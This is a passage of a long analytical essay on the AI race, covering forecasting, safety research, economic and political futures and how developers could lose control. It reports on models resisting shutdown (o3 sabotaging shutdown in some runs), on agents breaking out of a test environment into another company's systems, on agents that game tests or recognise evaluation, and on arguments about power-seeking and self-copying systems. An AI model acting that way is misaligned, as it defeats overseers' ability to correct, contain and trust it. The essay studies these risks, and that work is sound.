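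Choosing good experiments might be one of those limits. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested whether AI can do this, using eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model under test could only propose experiments and interpret the results, while a separate coding agent, kept the same in every run, carried them out. At least two of 24 recruited human experts attempted each problem under the same conditions, and the best human attempt served as the standard.

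Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that the best experts needed 2.3 times as much computing time as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same result, with a 95 per cent range from 1.15 to 4.37. If an expert used 40 hours on a chip, the model would typically need about 17. The efficiency of the leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

The study's other measure, the quality of a model's final result however long it took, kept doubling about every 14.6 months without accelerating. The new models therefore reach a good answer much sooner, but the best answer they find is improving no faster than before. The problems also gave quick, clear feedback, which much real research doesn't. The study is good evidence that AI can save experimental computing power on some research problems, but weaker evidence for an explosion of new ideas.

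### Forecasting the next model

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) writes that loss can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards to write code or solve scientific problems. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149, respectively, on a general measure of capability.

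A forecast of a model's loss also doesn't show which abilities the model will gain. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about AI risk, responded to OpenAI's chart by saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on it. Safety planning depends on that information because a developer needs to know, for example, whether its next model will be able to break into a bank.

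Outside forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of predictions, including his own, with what happened.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
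| Length of task that AI completes 80 per cent of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| When AI will solve a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, asked in December 2024) | September 2026 |

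Superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, made the largest errors, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated the pace of progress. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd calculates that someone who expected their six-month promises to take six to 18 months would have forecast well.

Todd's own forecasts are among those he grades, and several of the questions concern benchmarks, on which AI tends to improve faster than it changes ordinary life. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. But Todd did not conduct the survey of researchers, and its error of almost thirty years is hard to dismiss.

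Some causes of forecasting errors can be corrected. Todd says that his early forecasts were often halfway between the faster trend that began in 2024 and the slower one before it, because he was unsure the faster one would last. He also overlooked that a rise from 2 to 4 per cent on a benchmark can represent as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20. His forecasts improved after he corrected both mistakes at the end of 2025. That makes forecasting easier to improve than the other two kinds of understanding, at least for test scores and revenue.

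The direction of the errors still matters for safety, because a government that expects an ability in 2030 and sees it arrive in 2026 has four fewer years to prepare. And if the most accurate forecasts come from the heads of AI companies, governments face an awkward choice between trusting people with a commercial interest and relying on independent experts who have underestimated the pace of progress.

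### Does safety research need stronger models?

If researchers learn about AI by building it, slowing down would also slow the research that makes it safe. Pachocki grants much of this, saying that concrete progress on alignment and monitoring has generally been "very intertwined" with general progress in AI. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give the kind of answers that people rate highly, is an alignment method that was also key to making the first AI assistants. Nobody could have monitored the written reasoning of reasoning models before those models existed.

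Interpretability has also benefited from work on capabilities. Researchers originally found almost no easily interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an old image network. Cammarata rebuilt the network with design changes that engineers had introduced to help deep networks learn, and 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. If developing a theory of generalisation requires help from more powerful AI, a long halt could leave researchers without such a theory.

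The reply is that safety researchers need capable models, but not a new one every few months. Cammarata improved InceptionV1 without making it larger or giving it more data. Shone and Dunlap found their "John" neuron in a small Llama model that Meta had released in 2024. A pause in frontier training would not have prevented either discovery. Rapid development can even make such research less useful because, as Wiener argued in 1960, understanding can arrive too late to help. If researchers take a year to work out how a model generalises and its developer releases a replacement every four months, their findings will describe a model three generations old.

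Progress in AI can also weaken the tools it provides for understanding models. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, and within two years its chief scientist reported that the reasoning such models write out had become a less reliable check on them. Two of the causes he names, greater skill at manipulating reasoning and stronger pretraining, are gains in capability. If these gains had come more slowly, researchers would have had longer to use this check and to look for a replacement.

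Whether AI will soon do safety research itself, as some hope, depends on which kinds of research it masters first. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to judge 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance and an estimated 77 per cent for human researchers. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that AI agents writing proposals from the literature up to 2025 matched the broad directions that human researchers took in 2026 but fell far behind in the concrete approaches.

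Both studies measure agreement with people, who may be wrong, and neither is directly comparable with the study in which Opus 5.5 beat the experts. Still, a plausible reason for the difference is that a computer can score an experiment on training efficiency within hours, while it is much harder to score whether a model will stay honest when it believes no one is watching. AI may therefore speed up capability research first. OpenAI says it cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace.

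Pachocki wants developers to direct automated research towards alignment and to slow down where they lack confidence in their safeguards. He does not treat the link between safety and capability as a reason to hurry. The best argument he sees for training much smarter models quickly is that people will need powerful AI to defend themselves against dangerous AI, but he writes that even this must not become "an excuse for recklessness".

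The objection is correct that slowing down does not by itself produce understanding. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted where its researchers could run Astra models, because Astra might have critical hacking abilities. The computing power allocated to experiments on those models fell by 59 per cent in the following week. But the allocation to other models rose enough to offset about 85 per cent of the drop, apparently because researchers moved some of their training and experiments to those models. A developer that slows its most advanced work will learn more about its existing models only if it assigns people and computers to study them.

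## Has anyone worked out what success would look like?

Even if researchers came to understand their models and an AGI did exactly what its owners told it, somebody would still have to decide what to tell it, and everybody else would have to live with the result. In *If We Succeed*, Stuart Russell (2022) wrote that AI researchers concentrate on achieving success and seldom consider its consequences.

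Alan Turing was an early exception, telling an audience in Manchester in 1951 that people should expect the machines to take control. Russell thinks Turing meant machines with the wrong goals, but Russell also worries that people would lose control passively, by relying too much on helpful machines. People could ask the machines to leave them some of the work, but effort is tiring, and Russell fears that designers would keep making the machines a little too helpful.

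The money at stake helps explain why developers press on without an answer. Russell imagines AGI giving everyone in the world the living standard of an American at the 88th percentile. Annual world output would rise from $76 trillion to about $750 trillion. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, a permanent gain is worth twenty times its annual value, so this one would be worth about $13.5 quadrillion. In *AI* (Russell, 2024), a talk to safety researchers, he compared this prize to a magnet that pulls harder as AGI gets closer, making it harder to stop or change direction. The calculation covers only the size of the gain, not how it would be shared.

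In 2020, Russell helped launch a project that asked more than 150 experts, including economists and science-fiction writers, to describe good futures in which AI can do most work. Russell and Susskind (2021) present six such futures in *6 positive AI visions for the future of work*, ranging from prosperity shared around the world to a deliberate limit on automation. They call none of them clearly achievable or desirable. The experts disagreed fundamentally about universal basic income. Some welcomed it because it would free people from work, while others thought it an admission that most people would have nothing of economic value to offer.

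### Four pictures of success

The most detailed picture of success from a developer is Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. It describes a future with millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields. Within five to ten years, these copies help defeat most diseases and lift billions of people out of poverty.

Amodei is less confident about society than about science. He thinks AI could make major discoveries in biology ten times as frequent, but he is less sure that it can make poor countries rich, and he sees no strong reason to expect it to favour democracy or peace. He admits to "a lack of clear answers" about how people would earn a living. They might receive a basic income, or AI systems might run the economy and reward people for whatever the systems judged worth rewarding. He says it would take a lot of experimentation to know whether such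 arrangements make sense.

In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) give OpenAI three goals: to build an automated AI researcher, to speed up economic growth while sharing the gains widely, and to give everyone on Earth a personal AGI. They reject complete automation as unfulfilling and dangerous, and want people to keep deciding what is worth doing. But AGI, as OpenAI defines it, would be better than people at most paid work, and Altman and Pachocki don't explain what would stop employers from replacing workers with it.

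They don't explain how the gains would reach people either. A personal AGI could help someone understand a medical bill or start a business, but it would not guarantee an income. If everyone can hire out the same AGI, competition will push the price of its work down towards the cost of running it. Most of the profit would then go to the owners of whatever remained scarce, such as computers and land.

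MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue against the common view that everything depends on alignment. They list "grand challenges", developments whose handling could change the expected value of the future by at least a thousandth of the difference between human extinction and the best possible civilisation. These include new weapons, seizures of power, the rights of digital minds and the ownership of resources in space. The paper is the most thorough account of the problems an aligned AGI would leave unresolved, but it doesn't describe the society that people should be preparing for.

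Some opponents of the race want the benefits of AI without AGI. They argue that new medicines and materials may need only powerful tools, and that AGI adds the ability to replace workers entirely. In his 2024 talk, Russell described one such tool, a system that only chooses the next valid step in a mathematical proof. It could not lie to anyone, and he thinks it would be reasonably easy to prove safe. With tools instead of AGI, people would keep more of their work and more control. But a company can connect several tools to make something close to a worker, and employers would probably pay more for that than for the tools, so someone would have to define and enforce the boundary between tools and AGI.

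### If the economy no longer needs workers

Workers can strike, and governments need people to pay taxes and staff their offices. Democracy rests on this dependence, as Amodei argues in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay. If the economy can run without most people, they lose bargaining power even if they keep the vote. This could happen even if every machine obeyed, because each employer would ask for cheaper work and get it.

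People disagree about whether labour would lose its value. About 250 years ago, 90 per cent of Americans lived on farms. Machines first made farmers more productive, since a farmer who has to do only a tenth of the work can produce ten times as much. Later the machines took over nearly all the farm work, and people moved to factories and then to offices.

Amodei would bet "pretty strongly" against a repeat. AI can learn many kinds of office work at once, so someone who loses a job in finance can't easily move to a similar one in law. Developers also train each new model on tasks that the last one did badly, including tasks that people might have found work doing. In 2025 he predicted that AI could displace half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years. AI has not yet had large effects on overall employment, but the five years are not over.

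Economists usually reply with the law of comparative advantage, which holds that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI system can write 1,000 contracts or 500 lesson plans, while a person can write one contract or one lesson plan. The AI gives up two contracts for each lesson plan it writes, while the person gives up only one, so the person should write lesson plans and trade them for contracts.

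The law of comparative advantage guarantees that the person has something to sell, but it doesn't guarantee a living wage. If an hour of the AI's time costs $1, it can write a lesson plan for a fifth of a cent, and nobody will pay a person more than that for an hour's work. If computers are so scarce that the AI's hour costs $10,000, the person can earn up to $20. So comparative advantage protects wages only while AI is scarce, and developers are spending hundreds of billions of dollars to make it abundant. Amodei adds that even tiny transaction costs could make trading with people not worthwhile for an AI.

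A government could tax the owners of AI and pay everyone an income. The World Economic Forum's *The secret to designing a positive future with AI?* (2020) compares life in such a world to a cruise, with people as mere passengers. Amodei finds this less worrying than the economic problem, because people already enjoy plenty of activities that earn them nothing and that others do better.

An income from the government also doesn't by itself give people bargaining power, because they depend on the government's willingness to keep paying it. Pensioners are a partial counterexample. Most no longer work, yet democracies treat them generously because they vote. This suggests that people without jobs can defend their interests as long as governments have to listen to voters.

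### Who commands the systems

Even a dictator needs soldiers, police officers and officials, any of whom may refuse an order. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a ruler with an automated army and bureaucracy would no longer face that risk. The better the systems obeyed, the safer the ruler would be. They expect this danger to arrive before a takeover by AI itself, because AI can more easily help people who already have power than seize power without them.

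A small lead could also become a very large one. If two economies grow exponentially at the same rate and one is a year ahead, it stays larger by the same proportion. But if their growth rates keep rising, the proportional gap widens. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of an economy whose size at time t is e^(t²), with a rival one step ahead on the same curve. The rival starts 2.7 times as large, and is about 20 times as large after one step and about 150 times as large after two. Nobody knows whether AI would make growth accelerate in this way.

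Rivals with comparable AI might keep one another in check. Amodei expects defences against AI-controlled drones or hacking to work only if the defender has AI of similar strength. Even then, he warns, several similarly strong powers could each repress their own people. He is most worried about the Chinese Communist Party, followed by democracies with advanced AI, other undemocratic states with large data centres, and AI companies, including his own. He said that power over AI became concentrated "almost overnight, almost by accident" (Fortune, 2026).

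Another safeguard would be AI that refuses some orders. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask what a system should do if a president gives it an order that may be unconstitutional, and how confident it should be before refusing. A system that refuses could prevent a coup, but its developer would then have a say in what an elected president can do.

Altman and Pachocki would rather spread power by giving everyone access to AI. That makes it harder for one group to dominate, but easier for a small group to build a biological weapon. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want wide access to advice from superintelligent AI, but not to especially dangerous knowledge. Someone would need the authority to decide which knowledge is too dangerous to share, so wide access does not fully solve the problem of who is in charge.

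### A century of change in a decade

The world's research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the total amount of thinking AI can do is growing more than 500 times as fast as the human total. Once AI does as much research as people do, total research would grow at roughly AI's pace. They think this will probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years.

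"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" illustrates how fast AI could drive change by compressing the century from 1925 into a decade. In this scenario, the United States drops an atomic bomb on Hiroshima three months after starting the Manhattan Project, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if he and his colleagues had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have taken a much riskier course. People's thinking would not speed up along with the technology, so living through such a decade would be like living through the real century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

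Amodei expects a slower and less even change. Cells take a fixed time to grow, clinical trials take years, and people are slow to change their habits. He still calls the pace he describes "probably close to the limits" of what society can absorb without extreme turbulence. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that progress would be uneven, with mathematics and computer science moving faster than drug development. This unevenness may make matters worse, because hacking tools could arrive well before the new medicines.

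AI advisers could help governments decide faster, and some delays are unnecessary. The American medicines regulator held a key meeting on the first Covid vaccine almost a month after the trial results, apparently in part because it had to give 15 days' notice. A legislature can shorten a notice period, but it has less control over how long voters take to understand a new technology and decide what they want from it. Slower progress also does harm, since people will die of diseases that faster research could have cured.

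### Would more time produce better answers?

Russell's complaint covers decades when progress was slow and nobody was racing to build AGI. Researchers had plenty of time to consider what success would mean, but few did. The most detailed accounts date from 2024 or later, when AGI seemed close, and OpenAI now has a chief futurist. So the race did not cause the original neglect and may have encouraged people to think about the question.

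Its effect depends on what an answer requires. MacAskill and Moorhouse think people can leave a problem to later AI unless the problem arises, or the chance to solve it passes, before that AI can help. The table applies this test to five questions.

| Question | What an answer requires | Does speed do harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Which molecules would make good drugs? | Better AI, which could quickly overtake today's research | Hardly |
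| When should an AI refuse a president's order? | A carefully drafted rule that the public accepts | Drafting can be fast, but acceptance takes time |
| How should people get an income if few of them work? | Trials long enough to reveal mistakes | Yes |
| Who may claim resources in space? | A treaty, which may take years to negotiate | Yes, if someone claims them first |
| How should rivals share power after AGI? | An agreement before anyone knows who will win | Yes |

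No amount of intelligence can replace some of these trials. A government that wants to know how a town fares after ten years without paid work has to wait ten years. A simulation might suggest an answer sooner, but people would have reason to distrust a prediction about a society that has never existed.

A race affects the last question in the table most directly. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's power and resources is worth more to a country than a 20 per cent chance of controlling all of them. Suppose two rivals each value a share s at √s, so that the first half is worth more to them than the second. If they have equal chances of winning everything, racing is worth 0.5 to each and a guaranteed half is worth 0.71, so both should accept an equal split.

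If one side's chance of winning rises to 90 per cent, it will reject any share below 81 per cent. Once it has won, it has no selfish reason to share. A binding agreement is therefore easiest to reach early, when neither side knows who will win, and a fast race leaves less time to reach one. Rivals would still need a way to make the agreement binding.

### Haven't societies always adapted?

The makers of earlier technologies did not foresee their effects either. Altman and Pachocki point out that electricity did not transform every household at once, and many of its uses emerged only as more people got access to it. Cars became broadly beneficial because societies added traffic laws, driving licences, crash tests and seat belts. Amodei notes that hunter-gatherers could not have imagined how people in an industrial society would find a purpose or make a living. On this view, demanding a complete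 plan for life after AGI is unreasonable, and a plan drawn up by a few companies might be worse than having no plan.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept part of this argument. They write that even someone trying hard in 1925 to predict the next century would have missed many of its main developments. They add that the century brought chaos and tragedy but left the world richer and freer.

But adaptation took time. The Ford Model T went on sale in 1908, and the United States did not require seat belts in new cars until 1968. Car crashes killed a great many people in that time, but they never threatened the country's ability to pass safety laws. Societies can learn by trial and error if they have time for several attempts and can survive each mistake.

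Nuclear weapons are a less comforting precedent. MacAskill and Moorhouse's figures imply an average of more than one nuclear close call per decade. Societies adapted with treaties and hotlines, but they were probably also lucky. Our survival is weak evidence that the risk was small, because no one would be here to assess the risk if we hadn't survived.

An obedient AGI would make some mistakes easy to correct and others very hard. A parliament that sets a basic income too low can raise it the following year. A ruler with a loyal automated army can stop anyone from holding another election. Human supporters grow old or change their minds, but a regime could replace its AI supporters with identical copies indefinitely. The history of adaptation is a good reason to leave much about work and daily life to later experiment, as long as change is slow enough for people to learn from the results.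 However, it does not justify postponing the decision about who will command the systems, because a mistake about that could leave nobody able to correct it.

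## How could a hurried project lose control of its system?

An AGI might also fail to do what its owners told it. Haste makes both sudden and gradual loss of control more likely. A developer could lose control suddenly if a capable system acted against it before anyone could intervene. Society could lose control gradually, even with every system working as intended, if people handed one decision after another to AI systems because their rivals did.

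### A system that slips away

The sudden route begins with the problem from the coin experiment, which is that training rewards what a model does, and different goals can produce the same behaviour. Suppose a company trains an agent to repair software and rewards it whenever the repaired program passes its tests. An agent whose goal is working software will earn high rewards, but so will one whose goal is only to pass the tests, or to win its overseers' approval. These agents behave differently only when broken software can pass the tests or when the overseers stop looking. Nobody can yet read a model's goals from its neurons, so developers have to rely mainly on testing.

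A developer that tests less finds fewer of its model's wrong goals. Suppose a model misbehaves in one out of every 1,000 situations. A developer that tries 3,000 situations has a 95 per cent chance of seeing the fault, while one that tries 300 has a 26 per cent chance. Both figures assume that the model can't tell it is being tested, but recent models are increasingly able to tell.

A wrong goal would matter less if the system let people correct it, but almost any goal gives a system some reason to resist correction. Stuart Russell's example is a robot told to fetch the coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off, so it has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, even though it doesn't fear death. Money, computing power and freedom from supervision are also useful for most goals.

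A counting argument makes this more precise. It starts with an agent that could end up in any of ten final states, each equally likely to be the one it values most. One of the ten is being switched off, and the agent can reach the other nine only by staying on, so the best plan for nine goals out of ten includes staying on. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved general versions of this result in 2021.

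However, the argument assumes random goals and perfect planning, while training favours particular goals and can reward a model for accepting correction. Sienicki and Sienicki conclude that a capable AI need not seek power, and that whether it does depends on how it is built and constrained.

A system that did seek power would also need the means to gain it, and a hurried project could provide them by delegating work to AI early. Piper (2026), in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, points out that OpenAI and Anthropic intend to hand over as much of their research as possible to AI within about two years. Eventually, people would only review reports and the results of experiments. A company that did this to save time would give its models influence over how it trains their successors, as well as large amounts of computing power.

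Self-improvement would then leave people less time to correct faults. Suppose the first model in a series takes eight months to build its successor, each later model takes half as long as the one before, and people need three months to discover a serious fault in a new model. They would find a fault in either of the first two models before it built its successor. But the third would take only two months, so its successor could inherit a fault before anyone knew about it. AI could help people find faults sooner, but people would then be relying on systems they had not yet checked.

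Secrecy makes outsiders less likely to notice a problem. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic's models had recently been improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of help from AI. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that Anthropic redacted the evidence METR had found most useful, on the grounds that it might help other companies develop similar techniques. A developer with no rivals would have had less reason to redact it.

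In the last step, the system escapes its developer's control. A company can switch off a model on its own computers, but not copies that run elsewhere. Curi and colleagues report that Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has warned of "self-sovereign" agents that could earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks. Rendall and colleagues add that systems able to copy themselves could outnumber people.

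Developers can learn from the failures of weaker systems, but a stronger system may not fail in the same way. If it can tell that people would stop it, it has a reason to behave well until they can no longer stop it, and developers might not get a second attempt after that.

A race also discourages developers from investigating problems even when they have the chance. A company that is one month ahead and needs two months to investigate a worrying result will lose its lead if it investigates. Its managers may tell themselves that a rival would build a system with the same fault anyway.

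### What happened in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test left their intended environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Experts disagreed about whether the agents had gone rogue. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, that they had not gone rogue but had cheated to do what OpenAI asked. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, thought they had, because they went far beyond what OpenAI intended, but he did not think they had developed malicious goals of their own. On either view, the agents gained unauthorised access because it helped with their task, which is a small example of the behaviour that the argument about power predicts.

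The incident is strong evidence that a leading developer can fail to contain and supervise its own systems. Stephen Casper of Harvard was surprised that OpenAI had not been monitoring each agent's actions as a whole, which he said should be standard. The public learned details of many similar cases involving OpenAI's agents only around the beginning of September.

The July incident is much weaker evidence that people could lose control for good. The intruders obtained several credentials and a limited set of internal data, and OpenAI paused parts of its development afterwards. Sienicki and Sienicki write that for such a failure to become permanent, the harm would have to spread widely, people would have to fail to stop it, and civilisation would have to be unable to recover. None of that happened in July, and evidence that a system can escape does not show that the later steps would follow.

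It is also unclear how much the race had to do with it. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta, said that this kind of testing was normal and that the difference was how capable the models had become. A company in a hurry is more likely to neglect precautions, but companies without close rivals neglect security too.

### Decisions that people cannot take back

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control even if no AI system escaped or disobeyed. Like Amodei, the paper argues that institutions serve people partly because they need people. In the United States, workers earn about 60 per cent of national income, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 per cent of the economy. People also influence institutions deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. But those choices carry less weight if AI earns most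 of the money and does most of the work.

Competition would push companies to let AI make decisions alone. Suppose two banks use AI to recommend whether to grant each loan, but a loan officer decides. If one bank removes the officer from the decision, it can answer customers in minutes instead of days and charge less, so the other has to do the same or lose its customers. The second bank's managers may be convinced that their loan officers catch important mistakes, but they can't afford to keep the officers. Kulveit and colleagues expect similar pressure on decisions about investments and suppliers, and think companies with strict human oversight could become uncompetitive.

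People then lose the ability to take decisions back from AI. If people expect AI to take over a skill, companies stop teaching it and students stop learning it, even before AI has mastered it. After twenty years, the bank may have nobody who has ever judged a loan application. To reverse the change, it would have to train new loan officers from scratch while its rivals continued to operate without them.

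People can sometimes recover a lost skill. In the 2000s the United States found it could no longer make Fogbank, a secret material for its nuclear warheads, because it had kept few records and most of the experts had left. Relearning the process cost about $69 million and delayed the work by at least a year. But Fogbank was only one material, and scientists in related fields could help. Recovery would be much harder if people had stopped practising most skilled work at the same time.

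Kulveit and colleagues think that taxing AI companies to support people without jobs would shift the problem instead of solving it. A government that relied on taxes from AI companies would resemble an oil state, which can ignore its citizens because it doesn't need their taxes. Governments also compete with each other, so a country that keeps people in charge of defence or economic planning may fall behind one that hands those jobs to AI.

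People could lose control without an obvious disaster. They might remain wealthy but lose their say in what the economy produces. In a worse case, AI-run businesses would outbid them for land and energy until they could not afford even necessities. Aligning each system with its owner's wishes would not prevent either outcome, because every system could follow its instructions while society as a whole moved away from what people want.

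Haste makes it harder to notice and reverse mistakes. A bank that isn't rushed could compare its AI with its loan officers for several years and keep some officers in practice. A bank that expects its rival to automate next month is more likely to skip the comparison and dismiss all its officers. If AI companies automate their own research in the same way, a gradual loss of control could lead to a sudden one, because the people responsible for supervising the most capable systems would lose their skills.

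In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios leave out resistance. Kulveit and colleagues describe many feedback loops that make matters worse, but none that would slow the decline. Jedlička argues that people respond to what they expect as well as to what has already happened, just as a bank can fail because depositors fear it will and withdraw their money. Fear of advanced AI could therefore cause conflict before the AI exists, and countries might take quite different paths. The November protests outside Anthropic's headquarters fit this view.

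Kulveit and colleagues expect that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture, and that governments could use AI to stop unrest before it had any effect. This answer is reasonable for the late stages but less convincing for the early ones, when governments and companies still need workers and soldiers. The outcome depends heavily on whether people object early enough, and a race gives them fewer years to do so.

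### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, doubt that AI will become a force that people cannot control. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they compare AI with electricity and the internet. They expect its largest effects on the economy and society to take decades, because it takes time to invent methods, turn them into products and persuade people to use them. They also expect people to stay in charge, with more and more of their work consisting of controlling AI. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a system that took its orders too literally would fail at minor jobs long before anyone trusted it with important ones.

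That last argument assumes that organisations try out a system on minor jobs first, but competition gives them a reason to shorten the trial. It also assumes that the trial would reveal any faults, but a faulty system could pass if it behaved well because it recognised the trial.

Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed to hospitals and courts, which are slow to adopt complicated prediction tools. AI Futures' *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that the most aggressive users set the pace, not the most cautious. In one study, 76 per cent of doctors were already using ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and many users in other professions had started without waiting for their institutions. The essay accepts that progress will be continuous but denies that this makes it safe, since a mountainside can be continuous and still too steep to ski down.

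AI companies are a stronger example than the doctors, who still decide on the treatment when they ask ChatGPT for a second opinion. The companies face few barriers to using their own models, and they could automate their research long before most hospitals change how they work.

In September, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) changed parts of their position in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They concede that they paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields, such as hacking.

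But they think their main claims have held up. The agents' misbehaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their tracks, which fits their view that dangers grow gradually and give society time to react. They believe known methods would have prevented the July incident. They would now put extra effort into control more than into alignment, where control means limiting and monitoring what an agent can do. They are cautiously optimistic that control can keep pace if companies invest in it.

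A race makes that condition harder to meet, since companies neglected even the methods that already existed. The evidence for gradual danger is also incomplete because it covers only the agents that people caught, and would miss any that hid their actions well.

In a separate note, Narayanan argued that automating every research task would not by itself cause an intelligence explosion, because people would still do the work that falls between tasks and is hard to specify. AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, yet they still need software engineers, and it is unclear how much better their products have become. That human work slows the research down but also lets people oversee it. This safeguard would disappear if AI could build its successor without people, and Narayanan wants regulators to focus on this case.

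The two sides partly agree about what would be dangerous but disagree about how likely it is. Competition matters because a developer that removes the human bottleneck may get ahead of one that keeps it.

### Limits on self-improvement

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that rapid self-improvement is possible. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2025), he argues that defenders of the hypothesis assume very fast growth without enough evidence. Rendall and colleagues, who take the danger seriously, wrote in October 2026 that this argument might be one of the two strongest against an intelligence explosion.

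Thorstad's main reason is that good ideas become harder to find. Doubling the number of components on a computer chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Research also has bottlenecks. If AI did nine-tenths of the work instantly and the remaining tenth took as long as before, research as a whole would be only ten times as fast.

In a simple model of self-improvement, each doubling of AI's ability also doubles the speed of AI research, and the first doubling takes 12 months. Whether later doublings take less time depends on how much more research each one requires than the last.

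| Research needed for each doubling, compared with the one before | Length of the first four doublings, in months | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as much | 12, 9, 7, 5 | Speeds up |
| Twice as much | 12, 12, 12, 12 | Stays steady |
| 3 times as much | 12, 18, 27, 41 | Slows down |

The chip figures cover roughly 21 doublings, so each doubling needed only about 14 per cent more researchers than the last. If AI research were similar, progress would speed up. The bottlenecks are therefore a better objection than the scarcity of ideas. AI researchers would have to share a limited number of computers and wait for experiments to finish, so doubling their ability might speed up research by much less than a factor of two.

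The evidence from 2026 is mixed. METR's estimate suggests that AI is already speeding up Anthropic's research, but in Jaffe and Sherburn's study the best results models could reach were improving no faster than before. If Thorstad is right, people would have more time to correct a mistake, which would remove much of the danger of the sudden route. But the extra time wouldn't itself correct a system's wrong goals, and the slow route doesn't depend on self-improvement.

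### Does intelligence bring a wish to survive?

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks people who fear an AI takeover confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. In a 2019 article, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that humans have a survival instinct because they evolved, and that AI, which did not evolve that way, has no reason to want to survive or dominate unless somebody builds in that wish.

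In a debate that year, Russell answered LeCun with the example of a robot told to fetch coffee, which needs no survival instinct because its task gives it a reason to stay switched on. LeCun replied that only a very foolish designer would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards. That may be true of designers who write the goals themselves, but today's developers train their models and can't be sure which goals the training produced.

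Experiments give some support to both Russell and LeCun. In 2025 the research organisation Palisade told o3, an OpenAI model, to allow itself to be shut down. In 7 of 100 runs, o3 sabotaged the shutdown and carried on with its task. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that models stopped resisting when the instructions made clear that shutdown had priority. The models had apparently misjudged which instruction mattered more. This fits LeCun's denial that they have a survival instinct, but it also fits Russell's argument, since he never claimed they have one.

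LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that is developing a different kind of AI. He has long argued that language models are a dead end and that future systems should plan towards explicit objectives, within safety limits that designers build in. If this works, developers would know more about the objectives their systems pursue, although they could still choose the wrong ones. But the leading developers are still building on language models, and a company in a race has little reason to start again with a safer design.

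### What the estimates are worth

Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The survey predates the first reasoning models, so it is now mainly of historical interest. The median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Other respondents were asked how likely people's inability to control AI was to cause the same outcome, and their median answer was 10 per cent. The outcome can't be more likely to happen through one cause than to happen at all, so the wording or the choice of respondents must have affected the answers.

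The survey's dates are even less consistent. Respondents gave a 50 per cent chance that AI could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but their forecast for fully automating every occupation did not reach 50 per cent until 2116. Both questions asked only what would be feasible, though some of the 69-year gap may reflect the time needed to adopt the technology. The forecasts in the December 2024 survey are no more reassuring, since they were off by almost thirty years on AI's progress in mathematics.

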